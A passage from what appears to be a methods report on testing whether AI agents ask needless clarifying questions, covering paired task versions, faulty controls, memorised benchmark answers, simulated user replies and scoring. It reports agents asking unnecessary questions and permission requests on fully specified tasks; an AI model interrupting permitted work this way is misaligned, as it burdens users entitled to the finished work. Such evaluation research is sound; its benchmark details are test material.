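This doesn't work when the incomplete version is a vague summary, because a long bug report can't be cut down to resemble one without losing necessary facts. The proposal in that case is to rewrite the complete version in the summary's style and at about the same length, but with all the necessary facts included. For the shop, a short complete version might be "Write `purge_inactive()` in `accounts/cleanup.py`, without arguments, to delete accounts with no login for 18 months, except those with unpaid invoices." The matching incomplete version would only change "no login for 18 months" to "no recent login". For a real software issue,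 someone would have to decide which facts are necessary, which takes far longer than asking a model for a summary. A smaller set of such pairs, alongside the original 500, would at least show whether style was causing the results.

The opposite approach is to make complete requests longer and messier. Wan and colleagues already have such versions, which keep every necessary fact and add distracting material. They use them to study wasted effort, but the same versions could also serve as controls to detect agents that ask clarifying questions because a request is untidy. Short complete requests would still be needed, because an agent that asks questions only when a request is short would pass the longer controls.

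A third approach keeps the request the same and changes what the agent can look up, as Liu and colleagues do when they alter data or tools. The shop's developer could write "whose owner has stopped logging in" in both versions. In the complete version, the repository would contain a data policy that defines this as 18 months without a login. In the incomplete version, the policy would omit the definition. The agent then can't tell the versions apart from the request alone. But this changes what the test measures, because a question on the complete version may mean that the agent didn't look in the repository first. This is useful to know, but it is different from asking for something already in the request.

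The evaluator should also check how well a crude rule separates complete requests from incomplete ones, such as sorting them by word count or by whether they contain code or words like "something". If word count alone sorts nine out of ten requests correctly, an agent with the same score hasn't shown that it noticed any missing facts. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't involve running an agent.

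### Paired and unpaired controls

Matsnev used each task in only one form, complete or incomplete. Half the chores in ALFWorld-Clarification are incomplete, and WebShop-Clarification splits its shopping requests the same way. Matsnev removed words such as "black" or "leather" from the incomplete requests but kept the type of product and the price limit. If an agent asks for clarification on an incomplete task, it gets the original goal and continues. Matsnev ran each method and model on 100 tasks from each test.

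This design still catches an agent that always asks. It also gives more variety without more computing, since 100 runs cover 100 different tasks instead of 50. The drawback is that the complete and incomplete tasks may differ in ways other than completeness.

A test might have 50 tasks about sending emails and 50 about converting files, and an agent that asks a question before every email and never before a conversion, whatever the request says. If, by chance, 35 of the 50 incomplete tasks are about emails, compared with 15 of the 50 complete ones, the agent asks on 70% of the incomplete tasks and 30% of the complete ones. It then appears moderately able to spot missing information. If the evaluator instead gives the agent both versions of all 100 tasks, it asks on 50% of each version and no longer appears to have this ability.

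Assigning tasks to the two halves at random and using more tasks both make such an imbalance less likely. An evaluator could also put equal numbers of emails and conversions into each half. But this balances only the features the evaluator thought of, and tasks differ in many others, such as difficulty or how dangerous a mistake would be. A pair holds all of these constant without anyone having to list them.

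Pairs also help with individual tasks. Suppose the agent asks "Should I log each deletion?" on both versions of the shop's task. The run on the complete version, which an unpaired test would lack, makes it easy to see that the question has nothing to do with the missing period. The question might also lead the evaluator to wonder whether the complete version left something out.

In their survey of related work, Huang and colleagues list seven benchmarks with incomplete tasks, including their own. Only three group more and less complete versions of the same task in their main evaluation: AM-Bench, LHAW (a test with long tasks) and UnderSpecBench (a test with instructions for running software systems).

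Unpaired controls are still useful alongside pairs. Every complete task in a pair has to contain something an editor could remove, which tends to favour requests with many names, numbers and conditions. Users also send requests such as "Run the tests" or "Undo that last change", which leave very little to delete. Adding a few dozen of these would take an afternoon and show whether the agent asks needless questions about short, ordinary requests. Their results should stay separate from those of the pairs, because easy controls could otherwise hide a high false-positive rate on the harder tasks.

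## Checking that the complete version is complete and the incomplete one is not

A complete version fails as a control if it also lacks information the agent needs. Suppose the online shop's repository had two functions for deleting an account, one that erases the record and one that only hides it, and the developers used both. The full request for `purge_inactive()` gives the 18 months but not which kind of deletion to use. An agent would be right to ask, but the evaluation would count the question as a false positive.

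### How a few faulty controls distort the results

Say 10% of the controls have a gap like this, and an agent asks a question on 2% of the sound controls and 80% of the faulty ones. For every 100 controls, it asks on 1.8 of the 90 sound ones and 8 of the 10 faulty ones. The measured false-positive rate is 9.8%, almost five times the true 2%. The general formula is:

measured rate = (1 − *f*) × *s* + *f* × *r*

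Here *f* is the share of controls that are faulty, *s* is how often the agent asks a question on sound controls, and *r* is how often it asks one on faulty controls. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the same controls are faulty every time. To keep this agent's measured rate within one percentage point of 2%, an evaluator could tolerate only about one faulty control in 78.

The distortion is worst for agents that are good at noticing gaps:

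| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on sound controls | 2% | 5% |
| Asks on faulty controls | 80% | 20% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 9.8% | 6.5% |

Agent B asks more needless questions than Agent A and overlooks most of the real gaps, yet it gets the better score.

The incomplete version has the same fault, so a question about the kind of deletion would count as necessary there even if the agent never noticed that the period was missing.

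### What human reviewers catch

The complete versions in Ambig-SWE come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Each task consists of a real GitHub issue, its repository and hidden tests that check the fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assume that these issues need no further information, because human reviewers had removed the unclear ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 issues from the original SWE-bench by 93 developers with Python experience. The developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 examples labelled by OpenAI's engineers. Three of them separately rated each issue from 0 (well specified) to 3, and OpenAI discarded the task if the most severe rating was 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Altogether, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the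 tasks.

One issue from the original set shows what a faulty control looks like. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting, and asks whether they have missed something. The agent first has to decide whether this is a bug. The developers chose to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for their exact warning message. An agent would therefore have very good reason to ask whether to make the setting work or retire it.

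OpenAI admits that the one-objection rule probably discards some good tasks. That is acceptable for a test of clarifying questions, because losing a good control does much less harm than keeping a faulty one. But the review can still let flawed tasks through. Issues rated 1, meaning a minor problem, stayed in. The reviewers had time to study each codebase but weren't necessarily experts in it, so they could overlook a choice that only its maintainers would recognise.

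Some faults did get through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in the tests or description of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 that o3 had trouble with. Some of those 362 may also have gaps that o3 happened to fill the way the tests expected.

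Most of these 82 tasks aren't faulty as controls, because the request is complete and the problem is in the grading. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a specific implementation detail. For example, the tests for one task on the code checker Pylint import a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, and the person who reported the problem wouldn't care what the function is called.

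Another 18.8%, or 26 tasks, have tests for behaviour that the issue never mentions. The original fix for a SymPy issue dealt with three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the issue describes only one. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, calls this category "underspecified prompts". The category is the closest either audit comes to a count of faulty controls, but even here an agent may have no reason to ask. The SymPy issue describes its one bug clearly, without hinting at the other two. Reviewers should therefore check separately whether each control's request leaves open something its author would care about and whether its tests accept every good solution. Faulty tests make the measurement of task success unreliable but may not affect the count of questions.

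The later audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter picked out 286 of its 731 tasks for closer review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those 286 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Two features of this review are worth copying. The agents could study the code in the repository, which often settles something that looks ambiguous in the request alone. The engineers formed their own opinion of a task before they saw the automated analysis, so the analysis couldn't bias them.

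### What automated checks and ratings can miss

A language model that reads the requests instead is likely to miss most of the underspecified ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with the human ratings of the 1,699 SWE-bench issues. Depending on the model and the instructions, the judges caught between 5% and 40% of the issues that people had flagged as underspecified. They were usually right when they did flag an issue. For example, people had also flagged 92% of the issues that Gemini 3 Pro flagged, but the model caught only 5% of all the issues people had flagged.

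Even the judge that caught 40% of the underspecified issues would be a weak filter. It would discard about 23% of all issues, and a third of those discards would be wrong. About 30% of the remaining issues would still be underspecified by the human standard, compared with 38% before filtering. That standard is strict, so some of the disagreement may come from overcautious reviewers, and newer models may do better. For now, if a model flags a control as underspecified, that is a good reason to recheck it, but if the model passes it, that is only weak evidence that the control is complete.

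In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues use programs to check each task's structure and a model judge to score the task. They then run a reference solution, the sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, in the real test environment and reject the task pair if the solution fails. This replay catches broken tools, missing records and impossible tasks.

Replaying the reference solution against the hidden tests can't show that the request is complete, because whoever wrote the solution already knew the answer. In the shop's task, the reference solution contains the 18-month figure, so it passes the tests whether the agent gets the complete request ("18 months") or the incomplete one ("has stopped logging in").

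AgentAbstain also has a critic, a second model that looks for counterexamples to the claim that an agent should hold back. The critic examines only the altered versions. An evaluator could give a similar critic the complete version and ask it for two reasonable readings that lead to different results.

Three annotators then rated a sample of 100 pairs and judged 96, 94 and 98 of them well designed. The rule from SWE-bench Verified, where one objection is enough to exclude an item, would exclude between 6 and 12 of those pairs, depending on how much the objections overlapped. Liu and colleagues report high agreement, which suggests the number is closer to 6. The ratings are encouraging, but they apply to whole pairs of every kind, so they don't directly measure the share of complete versions that have a gap.

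EA-Bench screened 792 candidate versions in two stages and kept 232. First, an AI-assisted checker compared each candidate with the task's requirements and the files the agent would see, and checked whether the agent could still infer a hidden fact. Where the task allowed, Wan and colleagues also ran a solution. Human experts then removed alterations that no real user would plausibly make.

The screening rejected 560 candidates, so it was selective, but that count doesn't show which faults it found. The experts mainly judge realism, so they could pass a believable request with an unnoticed second gap. The design's strength is that the checker looks at the files as well as the request, because the files resolve many apparent gaps.

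Reading the questions that agents ask on the complete versions can reveal problems that these checks miss. In one complete EA-Bench task, Kimi K3 asked which of several addresses was the recipient's confirmed home address for a delivery. A file in the task already gave the confirmed destination for that purchase, so the question was a false positive. If the file had not included it, the task would have been a faulty control.

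Reviewing only the controls that drew questions takes little work. In the earlier example, Agent A's questions would lead a reviewer to about 10 of every 100 controls, and 8 of those would be faulty. Once those 8 are removed, Agent A's measured rate returns to about 2%. But Agent B's questions alone would expose only 2 of the 10 faulty controls, so the reviewer should pool the questions from all agents and remove each faulty control from every agent's results. It also helps to hide which agent asked each question, in case the reviewer is more lenient with one of them.

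### When the agent can recover the missing detail

The opposite fault occurs when the agent can still find a detail that the author removed to make the task incomplete. An agent that looks up the detail and continues is then marked as missing a question, even though it did what its user would want.

In coding tasks, for example, a vague issue may omit the locations of the files to change, but an agent can usually find them by searching the repository, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues regard them as redundant information. When the researchers required agents to interact with the simulated user, the agents still got file locations from the user on 9% to 31% of the issues, depending on the model.

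An agent should also be able to find each detail without excessive searching. Without a user to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code so extensively and tried so many solutions that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 vague issues to save money. If an agent needs an hour to find a fact that the user could supply in five seconds, asking may be better. The evaluator should decide beforehand how much searching is reasonable.

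Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, test recoverability by experiment. A language model first divides a complete request into pieces of information. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, the first for how badly a wrong value would damage the task and the second for how easily an agent could recover the right value. The piece's priority for removal is the first score multiplied by one minus the second. An output filename that nobody could guess has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

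These scores are only predictions. The researchers therefore remove one or two pieces, run agents on the result several times and compare where the runs end up. They describe each end state by which of the task's checkpoints the agent passed. For 233 altered versions of office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, the trials gave these results:

| Class | What happened in the trials | Versions |
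|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 146 |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the end states differed | 54 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 15 |
| New task | Every run failed in the same way, but a model judge found that the agents had done what the altered request said | 18 |

The last class covers a problem that people might miss by reading alone. Removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" still leaves a complete request for all users. Pu and colleagues discard such pairs.

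Trials also have weaknesses, since an agent can fail because the task is too hard. On 4 of the 13 office tasks, every reference model failed even with complete instructions, so no version of those 4 tasks can count as benign, however trivial the removed detail. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem in the two other benchmarks they used by keeping only tasks that each reference model had solved at least once in three attempts, which is the better rule.

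The classes also depend on the agents. Without a user to ask, GPT-5.2 solved none of the coding tasks in the outcome-critical class, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three attempts. Claude may have searched the code better, guessed better or memorized the answers. The class was much more reliable for the MCP-Atlas tasks, which use online tools, as no model solved more than 14% of them.

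An agent can succeed without finding the missing detail. In EA-Bench, Wan and colleagues found that 22.7% of the successful results on the easier altered tasks relied on facts the agent hadn't confirmed. An evaluator can check for this by searching the record of a successful run for the point where the agent found the detail.

### Harmless removals as a second kind of control

Each benign version is missing a detail, like a properly incomplete version, but agents still finish it correctly. If an agent asks about the missing detail anyway, it is probably reacting to the gap without checking whether it matters. Testing on the original task can't reveal this, because that detail isn't missing.

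GPT-5.2 seems to have this problem. In the basic set-up for the office tasks, it asked a question in 74% of runs on outcome-critical versions and 58% of runs on benign ones. When Pu and colleagues had it plan its work explicitly, it asked in 77% of outcome-critical runs and 88% of benign ones. With only 15 benign versions, the difference between 77% and 88% may be chance, but 58% and 88% are both high for tasks that agents can finish without help.

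A benign removal can still lower an agent's success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the originals of all 15 benign office versions but only 73% of the versions themselves, and a question might have helped with the rest. Evaluators should therefore confirm that the agent under test can finish these controls without asking, and then report them in a separate column from the complete versions.

What counts as harmless is also partly a matter of taste. A user may want an agent to confirm a delivery address it inferred from old orders, even if the inference is nearly always right. The trials measure only whether the agent could finish the task, so they can't establish whether the user wanted to be consulted.

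### Tasks the agent has already seen

Another problem with public tasks is that the agent may have learned the answer in training. If its training data included the original issue and the real fix, it can still supply a detail deleted from the request, so it may not ask a question on either version.

OpenAI found good evidence of such memories. It had GPT-5 try to extract details of SWE-bench Verified tasks from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 exchanges per task. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce parts of both the description and the fix.

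Remembering tasks lowers both an agent's measured recall and its false-positive rate. Suppose an agent remembers 30 of 100 pairs and asks no questions on either version of those. On the other 70, it asks on 80% of the incomplete versions and 10% of the complete ones. Its measured recall is then 56% and its false-positive rate is 7%. These figures understate both how well it notices gaps and how often it asks unnecessary questions on tasks it doesn't remember, so neither predicts its behaviour on a company's private code.

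An agent's memory can also hide a fault in a control by supplying details that the task leaves out. The tests for one Django task need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. An evaluator who accepted any control that some agent had solved would have accepted this one. Likewise, Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps in the vague issues from its own knowledge, which may have inflated its results.

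The safest remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. If a task is already public, an evaluator can change the fact that the incomplete version leaves out. If the shop's task were public, for example, the complete request could say 14 months instead of 18, with the hidden tests changed to match. An agent that wrote 18 on the incomplete version without asking would then show that it remembered the original task. This won't work for every bug report, because the right fix often has no number or name that can be changed easily.

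### Accepting a pair

The following procedure combines these checks. It is a proposal, and steps 1 and 2 matter most.

1. **Read the complete version.** Give two or three people who didn't write it the request, the files and the tools. Ask them to list anything they would need to know before starting. If one of them raises a point that would affect the result and isn't answered in the material, fix the task or reject it.
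2. **Read the incomplete version.** Give it to different people, who should name the missing fact without a hint. If they find the fact in the files, either delete it there in both versions or keep the task as a harmless removal. If what remains is simply a different task, reject the pair.
3. **Check the grading.** Run the reference solution, another correct solution written differently, and one with a plausible wrong value for the removed fact. The tests should accept the first two and reject the third.
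4. **Run agents that can't ask.** Use at least two models, several times each. They should solve the complete version at least once and should usually fail the incomplete one. If they succeed on the incomplete one, find out whether they looked up the fact, guessed it or remembered it.
5. **Test for memory.** Give the model the incomplete request without the files and ask for the missing value. If it repeatedly gives the exact value where many would be plausible, change the value or replace the task.
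6. **Review questions after the main test.** Collect every question that any agent asked on a complete version, hide the agents' names, and have someone check whether the answer was already available. (Questions about permission need a rule of their own.) Drop faulty pairs for all agents, and publish the rates from before and after along with the number of pairs dropped.

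## Running the agent and deciding what counts as an unnecessary question

Even with sound pairs, an evaluator can raise or lower the false-positive rate by changing the agent's instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three wordings of the instruction that lets a coding agent ask questions. The mildest tells the agent to ask if critical details are missing and otherwise to proceed without unnecessary questions. The strongest says that even minor ambiguities matter and that the agent should skip questions only if it is completely certain. An agent that obeys the strongest wording may well ask about a fully specified request, and it's hard to blame the agent for doing so.

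### Giving both versions the same conditions

The instruction has to be identical for both versions of a task and true of both. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* adds a warning to its prompt that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. This suits tasks with something removed, but on a complete task the warning prompts the agent to look for a gap that isn't there, and the mention of the grader gives it a reason to double-check formats and wording. In one experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues went further and told the agent outright that the user was holding back details. They sensibly dropped that prompt when they tested whether agents could tell complete issues from incomplete ones.

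A neutral wording might be "You can use the `ask_user` tool to put questions to the user. If you have none, carry on with the task." The evaluator should publish whatever wording they use. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user first. Presenting the same 48 decisions in five equivalent formats changed how often a model chose to act by 4 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also asked less often when they had to do the task than when they judged a proposed action, so a test of clarifying questions should have the agent do the task.

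The agent also needs the same way to ask in both versions of the task. Matsnev gives agents a `request_clarification` action, which signals that the goal is unclear but has no field for a question. Uses of this action are very easy to count, but on a fully specified task the evaluator has to guess what the agent wanted to know. The `ask_user` tool in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* is more useful because it has a field for the question. Some agents will ignore the tool and ask in an ordinary message, so the evaluator should search those messages too.

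Some harnesses automatically pause for the user to approve a command. These pauses result from the software's settings, so they are not evidence about the model's judgement. Huang and colleagues bypassed the approval prompts in Codex, so the prompts are not included in the count.

Time and step limits should also match across versions of a task. Huang and colleagues stopped runs at 300 seconds and kept the unfinished ones in their results. The limit was reached in 3.9% of runs on complete tasks and 9.5% of runs on tasks with ambiguous context. A run that times out before the agent asks anything counts as a run without a question, although the agent might have asked one later. Reporting the number of timeouts for each version lets readers judge how much this matters.

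Nothing the agent can see should reveal which version of the task it has. Huang and colleagues label their runs with names such as `bank_trans_filter_full_explicit`. These names help whoever analyses the results, but using one for the agent's working folder would reveal that the task is fully specified.

### Counting runs and counting facts

Huang and colleagues give the clearest published rules for deciding whether a run contains a question. It does if the agent openly asks the user, or whoever controls the run, for information or permission that the task needs. "Please specify the goal" counts even though it has no question mark. A request still counts if nobody answers it, the agent carries on regardless, or the run then times out.

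The rules for counting questions exclude those in the agent's private reasoning, rhetorical questions, questions it quotes from a file, and optional follow-ups unrelated to the current task. Saying "I'm not sure which source is right" doesn't count unless the agent asks someone about it. Stopping without producing anything doesn't count as asking a question.

When a task is fully specified, it is better to count any request for information that the agent makes in order to do the task, whether or not the information would help. Strictly speaking, a clarifying question asks for information the task needs. A fully specified task needs no more information, so a count limited to clarifying questions in this strict sense could miss questions about irrelevant details.

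This method gives each run a yes or a no. Wan and colleagues instead count the separate facts that the agent asks for. Their simulated user returns each answer with an identifier for the fact, and a separate step records what the agent requested, including anything that went unanswered. They then subtract the number of facts the agent needed to ask for:

excess requests = facts requested − facts needed

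A complete version has no missing facts, so every fact the agent requests is excess. On an incomplete version, subtracting the number of missing facts from the number requested can hide a mistake. An agent that needs one fact but asks for a different one gets an excess of zero, the same as an agent that asks for the right one.

Agents that ask for the same average number of facts per run can have very different false-positive rates. Suppose one agent asks for a single fact in 10 of 100 complete runs, and another asks for ten facts in one run and nothing in the other 99. Both average 0.1 facts per run, but their false-positive rates are 10% and 1%. The false-positive rate should be the main figure because each interruption in itself burdens the user. The number of facts is a useful addition because it helps show how much an agent asks for when it does interrupt.

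Counting facts also takes more judgement than counting runs that contain a question. In one run on an incomplete task, Huang and colleagues recorded an agent asking which company's transactions to find, where to write the output, and what schema or sort key to use. That run clearly contains a question, but the agent could be asking for three facts or four.

### Permission, confirmation and other hard cases

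The complete request for `purge_inactive()` could draw several kinds of question, and they shouldn't all count the same way:

| What the agent asks on the complete version | Type | False positive? |
|---|---|---|
| "How long must an account be inactive?" | Information in the request | Yes |
| "You wrote 18 months. Is that right?" | Confirmation | Yes |
| "Where do you store the last login date?" | Information in the files | Yes |
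| "Should I log each deletion?" | Optional preference | Yes |
| "May I edit `accounts/cleanup.py`?" | Permission | Separate column |
| "It's finished. Would you like a test for it too?" | Offer after the work | No |

Requests for permission are the hardest of these to classify. Pochampally describes a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The agent has the same information in both cases, but asking first is much more reasonable before a permanent deletion. An evaluation that counted that request as a false positive would favour an agent that permanently deletes files without asking.

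Counting requests for permission together with requests for information also distorts the results on incomplete versions. Suppose an agent asks "May I edit `accounts/cleanup.py`?" on both versions of the shop's task. The combined rule that Huang and colleagues use gives the agent credit for asking this on the incomplete version, even though it never detected that the period was missing. Recording the two kinds of question in separate columns avoids this error.

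Requests for permission should be counted separately from requests for information, but they interrupt the user just as much, and an agent that asks for approval before every edit is exhausting. The evaluator should therefore report three rates for the complete versions: the share of runs with a request for information, the share with a request for permission, and the share with either. The first is the false-positive rate. Some questions count as both kinds of request, such as "Shall I delete the old records, and where should the backup go?"

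Labeling each request for permission as right or wrong would be risky, because people disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios, and they agreed unanimously on only 79. It is simpler to settle the matter in the task by including a sentence such as "You don't need my approval to edit or delete files in this folder" in both versions of the request. Asking for that approval is then clearly unnecessary. Agents can follow rules like this. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy on when to ask, they averaged at least 97.3% accuracy across the cases where they should act and the cases where they should ask. All six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions, prompted by details about legal holds or reviews that were irrelevant to the rule.

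Requests for confirmation are easier to classify, although they can look conscientious. Wan and colleagues logged a run in which GPT-6 Astra asked about a credit against a bill: "Has this credit been confirmed and applied, or is it still pending?" They count this as one unnecessary request because the task's file listed the credit as currently effective. That rules out "still pending", though an accountant might object that a credit can be in effect before anyone applies it. This version of the task added distracting material but left out no facts, so it counts as complete here.

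Another model, HY4, asked whether update notifications should "be sent for each rescheduled meeting" when the task's document already instructed it to send them. The task was incomplete, but HY4 asked for four facts when it needed only two. A count of runs would record a needed question and miss the two unnecessary requests. Kimi K3 asked about the delivery address on an ordinary complete version, so its question counts as unnecessary whether the count is of runs or of requested facts.

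A confirmation such as "You wrote 18 months. Is that right?" shows that the agent read the request, while "How long must an account be inactive?" suggests that it didn't. Both questions interrupt the user unnecessarily, so both are false positives. Recording which kind the agent asked helps a developer decide whether to improve its reading or make it less cautious.

Asking for something in the files is a false positive if the agent could have found the answer within the amount of searching the evaluator set beforehand. In an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues that required questions, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details they could have found in the code. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there.

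A message near the end of a run counts as a question only if the user wouldn't get the finished work without replying. "It's finished. Would you like a test for it too?" is therefore not a false positive. Huang and colleagues recorded one agent that ended its run by asking for three missing pieces of information so that it could proceed. That counts as a question because the work wasn't done.

### How long to watch for questions

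Vijayvargiya and colleagues count questions only in an agent's first three turns because, they say, models rarely recover if they don't engage with the user early. In their main experiments, though, agents had 30 turns to produce a solution, or 100 for the two newest models. If an agent explores the code for ten turns and then asks "Should I log each deletion?", it has interrupted its user, but a three-turn window would miss the question.

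The short window also misses useful late questions on incomplete versions, so it can lower both the false-positive rate and recall. The effect is largest for agents that look around before they ask, which is a drawback because users would usually want agents to do that.

Matsnev counts a request for clarification at any step, which is the better default. The evaluator should watch until the agent finishes or the run ends, and record the step of the first question. Ideally, the evaluator also records whether the agent had already done something it couldn't undo. Anyone who wants a three-turn figure can still calculate it from the step number.

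### What the simulated user should reply

In a fully specified task, a clarifying question counts as a false positive regardless of the reply, but the reply affects whether the agent asks again, whether it finishes the task, and how many steps it takes.

The simplest choice is not to reply to the agent's questions, as Huang and colleagues did. This prevents a helpful or confusing answer from influencing the agent. But an agent that stops to wait for a reply on a complete version will fail a task it could have done, so the success rate partly measures how often the agent asks. This also affects Huang and colleagues' estimate of how much an answer would have helped on incomplete tasks. For each incomplete run in which the agent asked a question, they substitute the same agent's average result on the complete version. If the agent also stopped to ask on some complete runs, those failures lower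 the average and make answers look less valuable than they are.

The reply "I don't have that information" keeps the conversation going. Ambig-SWE uses it only when the full issue lacks the answer, and in that case it is a fair response to a question about something the user never considered. Using it for every question on a complete version would cause trouble, because an agent that overlooked the 18 months and asked for the period would be told that the user doesn't know it, which contradicts the request. The agent might then invent a period, ask again in other words or give up.

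Repeating the original request avoids that contradiction. On a complete task, Matsnev's rule of revealing the full goal would return the goal the agent already had, so the agent would learn nothing new and could carry on. The repetition may still help an agent that misread the request, which could slightly raise its success rate above what it would be without a user. Repeating the request also doesn't answer a question about permission or an optional preference.

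Some tests of question answering use a blunter reply. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user answers from background information and says "That is irrelevant" if the answer isn't there. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user compares the agent's question with one expected question and replies "irrelevant" if they don't match. A complete task has no expected question, so the second method would dismiss every question, including a sensible request for approval. A dismissal may also lower the count of later questions by discouraging the agent from asking again.

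A better simulated user would match its reply to the question. If the request or the files contain the answer, it gives only that answer, so "How long must an account be inactive?" gets "18 months." If the user wouldn't care, it says "No preference, you decide." If the agent asks permission to do something the request covers, it says yes. These rules should be the same for both versions of the task, and the simulated user shouldn't be told which version the agent has.

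A fixed "yes" isn't enough for the last kind of question. If an agent asks "Now or tonight?", the simulated user has to pick one. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from tool-using agents. In the 120 cases where the question simply asked for permission, the agent then used the proposed tool 97.5% of the time. This fell to 75% when the question mixed permission with a request for information, 65% when it offered an alternative, and 33% when it was about timing.

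The reply must also add no new requirements. Ning and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer only what the agent asks and to volunteer nothing. If the agent asks which friend paid for the tickets, the simulated user gives the name, but it doesn't give the amount until the agent asks for that too. The simulated user may not always follow such instructions, so the evaluator should check a sample of replies. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model examined 667 answers to each of two trained assistants. Of the hidden details that the simulated user revealed, only 1% for one assistant and 3% for the other were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. On complete versions, the evaluator should check for anything in a reply that isn't already in the request or the files.

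### Labelling the questions and repeating the runs

A program can count calls to an `ask_user` tool, but sorting the questions into types and finding any asked in ordinary messages requires reading the text. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do the first reading of 20,160 runs. It gave each run a yes-or-no label with supporting text, and the researchers then audited the labels against the records.

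The supporting text makes the labels quick to audit, which matters a great deal on complete versions because questions may be rare. Suppose an agent asks a question in 20 of 1,000 complete runs. A labelling model that finds 90% of those questions and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs will flag about 28 runs, 10 of them by mistake. The measured false-positive rate is then 2.8% instead of 2%, even though about 99% of the labels are correct. A person can read all 28 flagged runs in an afternoon and remove the mistakes. They can also read a random sample of the unflagged runs to roughly estimate how many questions the model missed.

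Labelling works best in two passes. In the first, the labeller finds each question and decides whether it asks for information or permission, without knowing which version the run came from. The second pass is the review for faulty pairs described earlier, which covers only questions from complete versions.

Matsnev ran each task once, Huang and colleagues three times and Pochampally five. In Pochampally's main test, models gave the same answer all five times on 53% to 94% of scenarios, depending on the model. Those models were choosing from a menu of responses, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to vary.

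Three to five runs of each version is a reasonable minimum. The false-positive rate should be the share of all those runs that contain a question, not the share of tasks on which the agent asked at least once, because the latter tends to rise with the number of runs. An agent with a 5% chance of asking on any run has a 23% chance of asking at least once in five runs.

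## Scoring the two versions together

Each run is labelled yes or no for whether the agent asked a clarifying question. Several common scores computed from these labels give an agent that always asks more credit than it deserves. With F1, such an agent can even rank above one that decides whether to ask by reading the request.

The scores use the counts in the four cells: needed questions (true positives, TP), missed questions (false negatives, FN), questions on complete versions (false positives, FP), and correct decisions to proceed without asking (true negatives, TN).

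| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of incomplete runs with a question |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of complete runs with a question |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of runs with a question that were on incomplete versions |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | Share of runs with the right behaviour |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | An average of precision and recall that stays near the lower one |
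| Youden's J | recall − false-positive rate | How much more often the agent asks when something is missing |
| Paired accuracy | pairs right on both versions / all pairs | Share of pairs in which the agent asks only on the incomplete version |

Matsnev uses recall, precision, F1 and accuracy in this form, treating a request for clarification as a prediction that the task is incomplete. Ask-F1, the HiL-Bench score, applies the F1 formula to gaps and questions instead of runs. Its recall is the share of gaps found, and its precision is question-level precision. For the earlier example of 80% and 8%, Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

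### Four agents on 100 pairs

Suppose an evaluator runs four agents once on each version of 100 pairs. One always asks a clarifying question and one never does. A sparing agent asks on 50 incomplete versions and no complete ones. A moderate agent asks on 70 incomplete versions and 10 complete ones.

| | Always asks | Never asks | Sparing | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
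| False-positive rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Precision | 50% | undefined | 100% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Paired accuracy | 0% | 0% | 50% | 60% to 70% |

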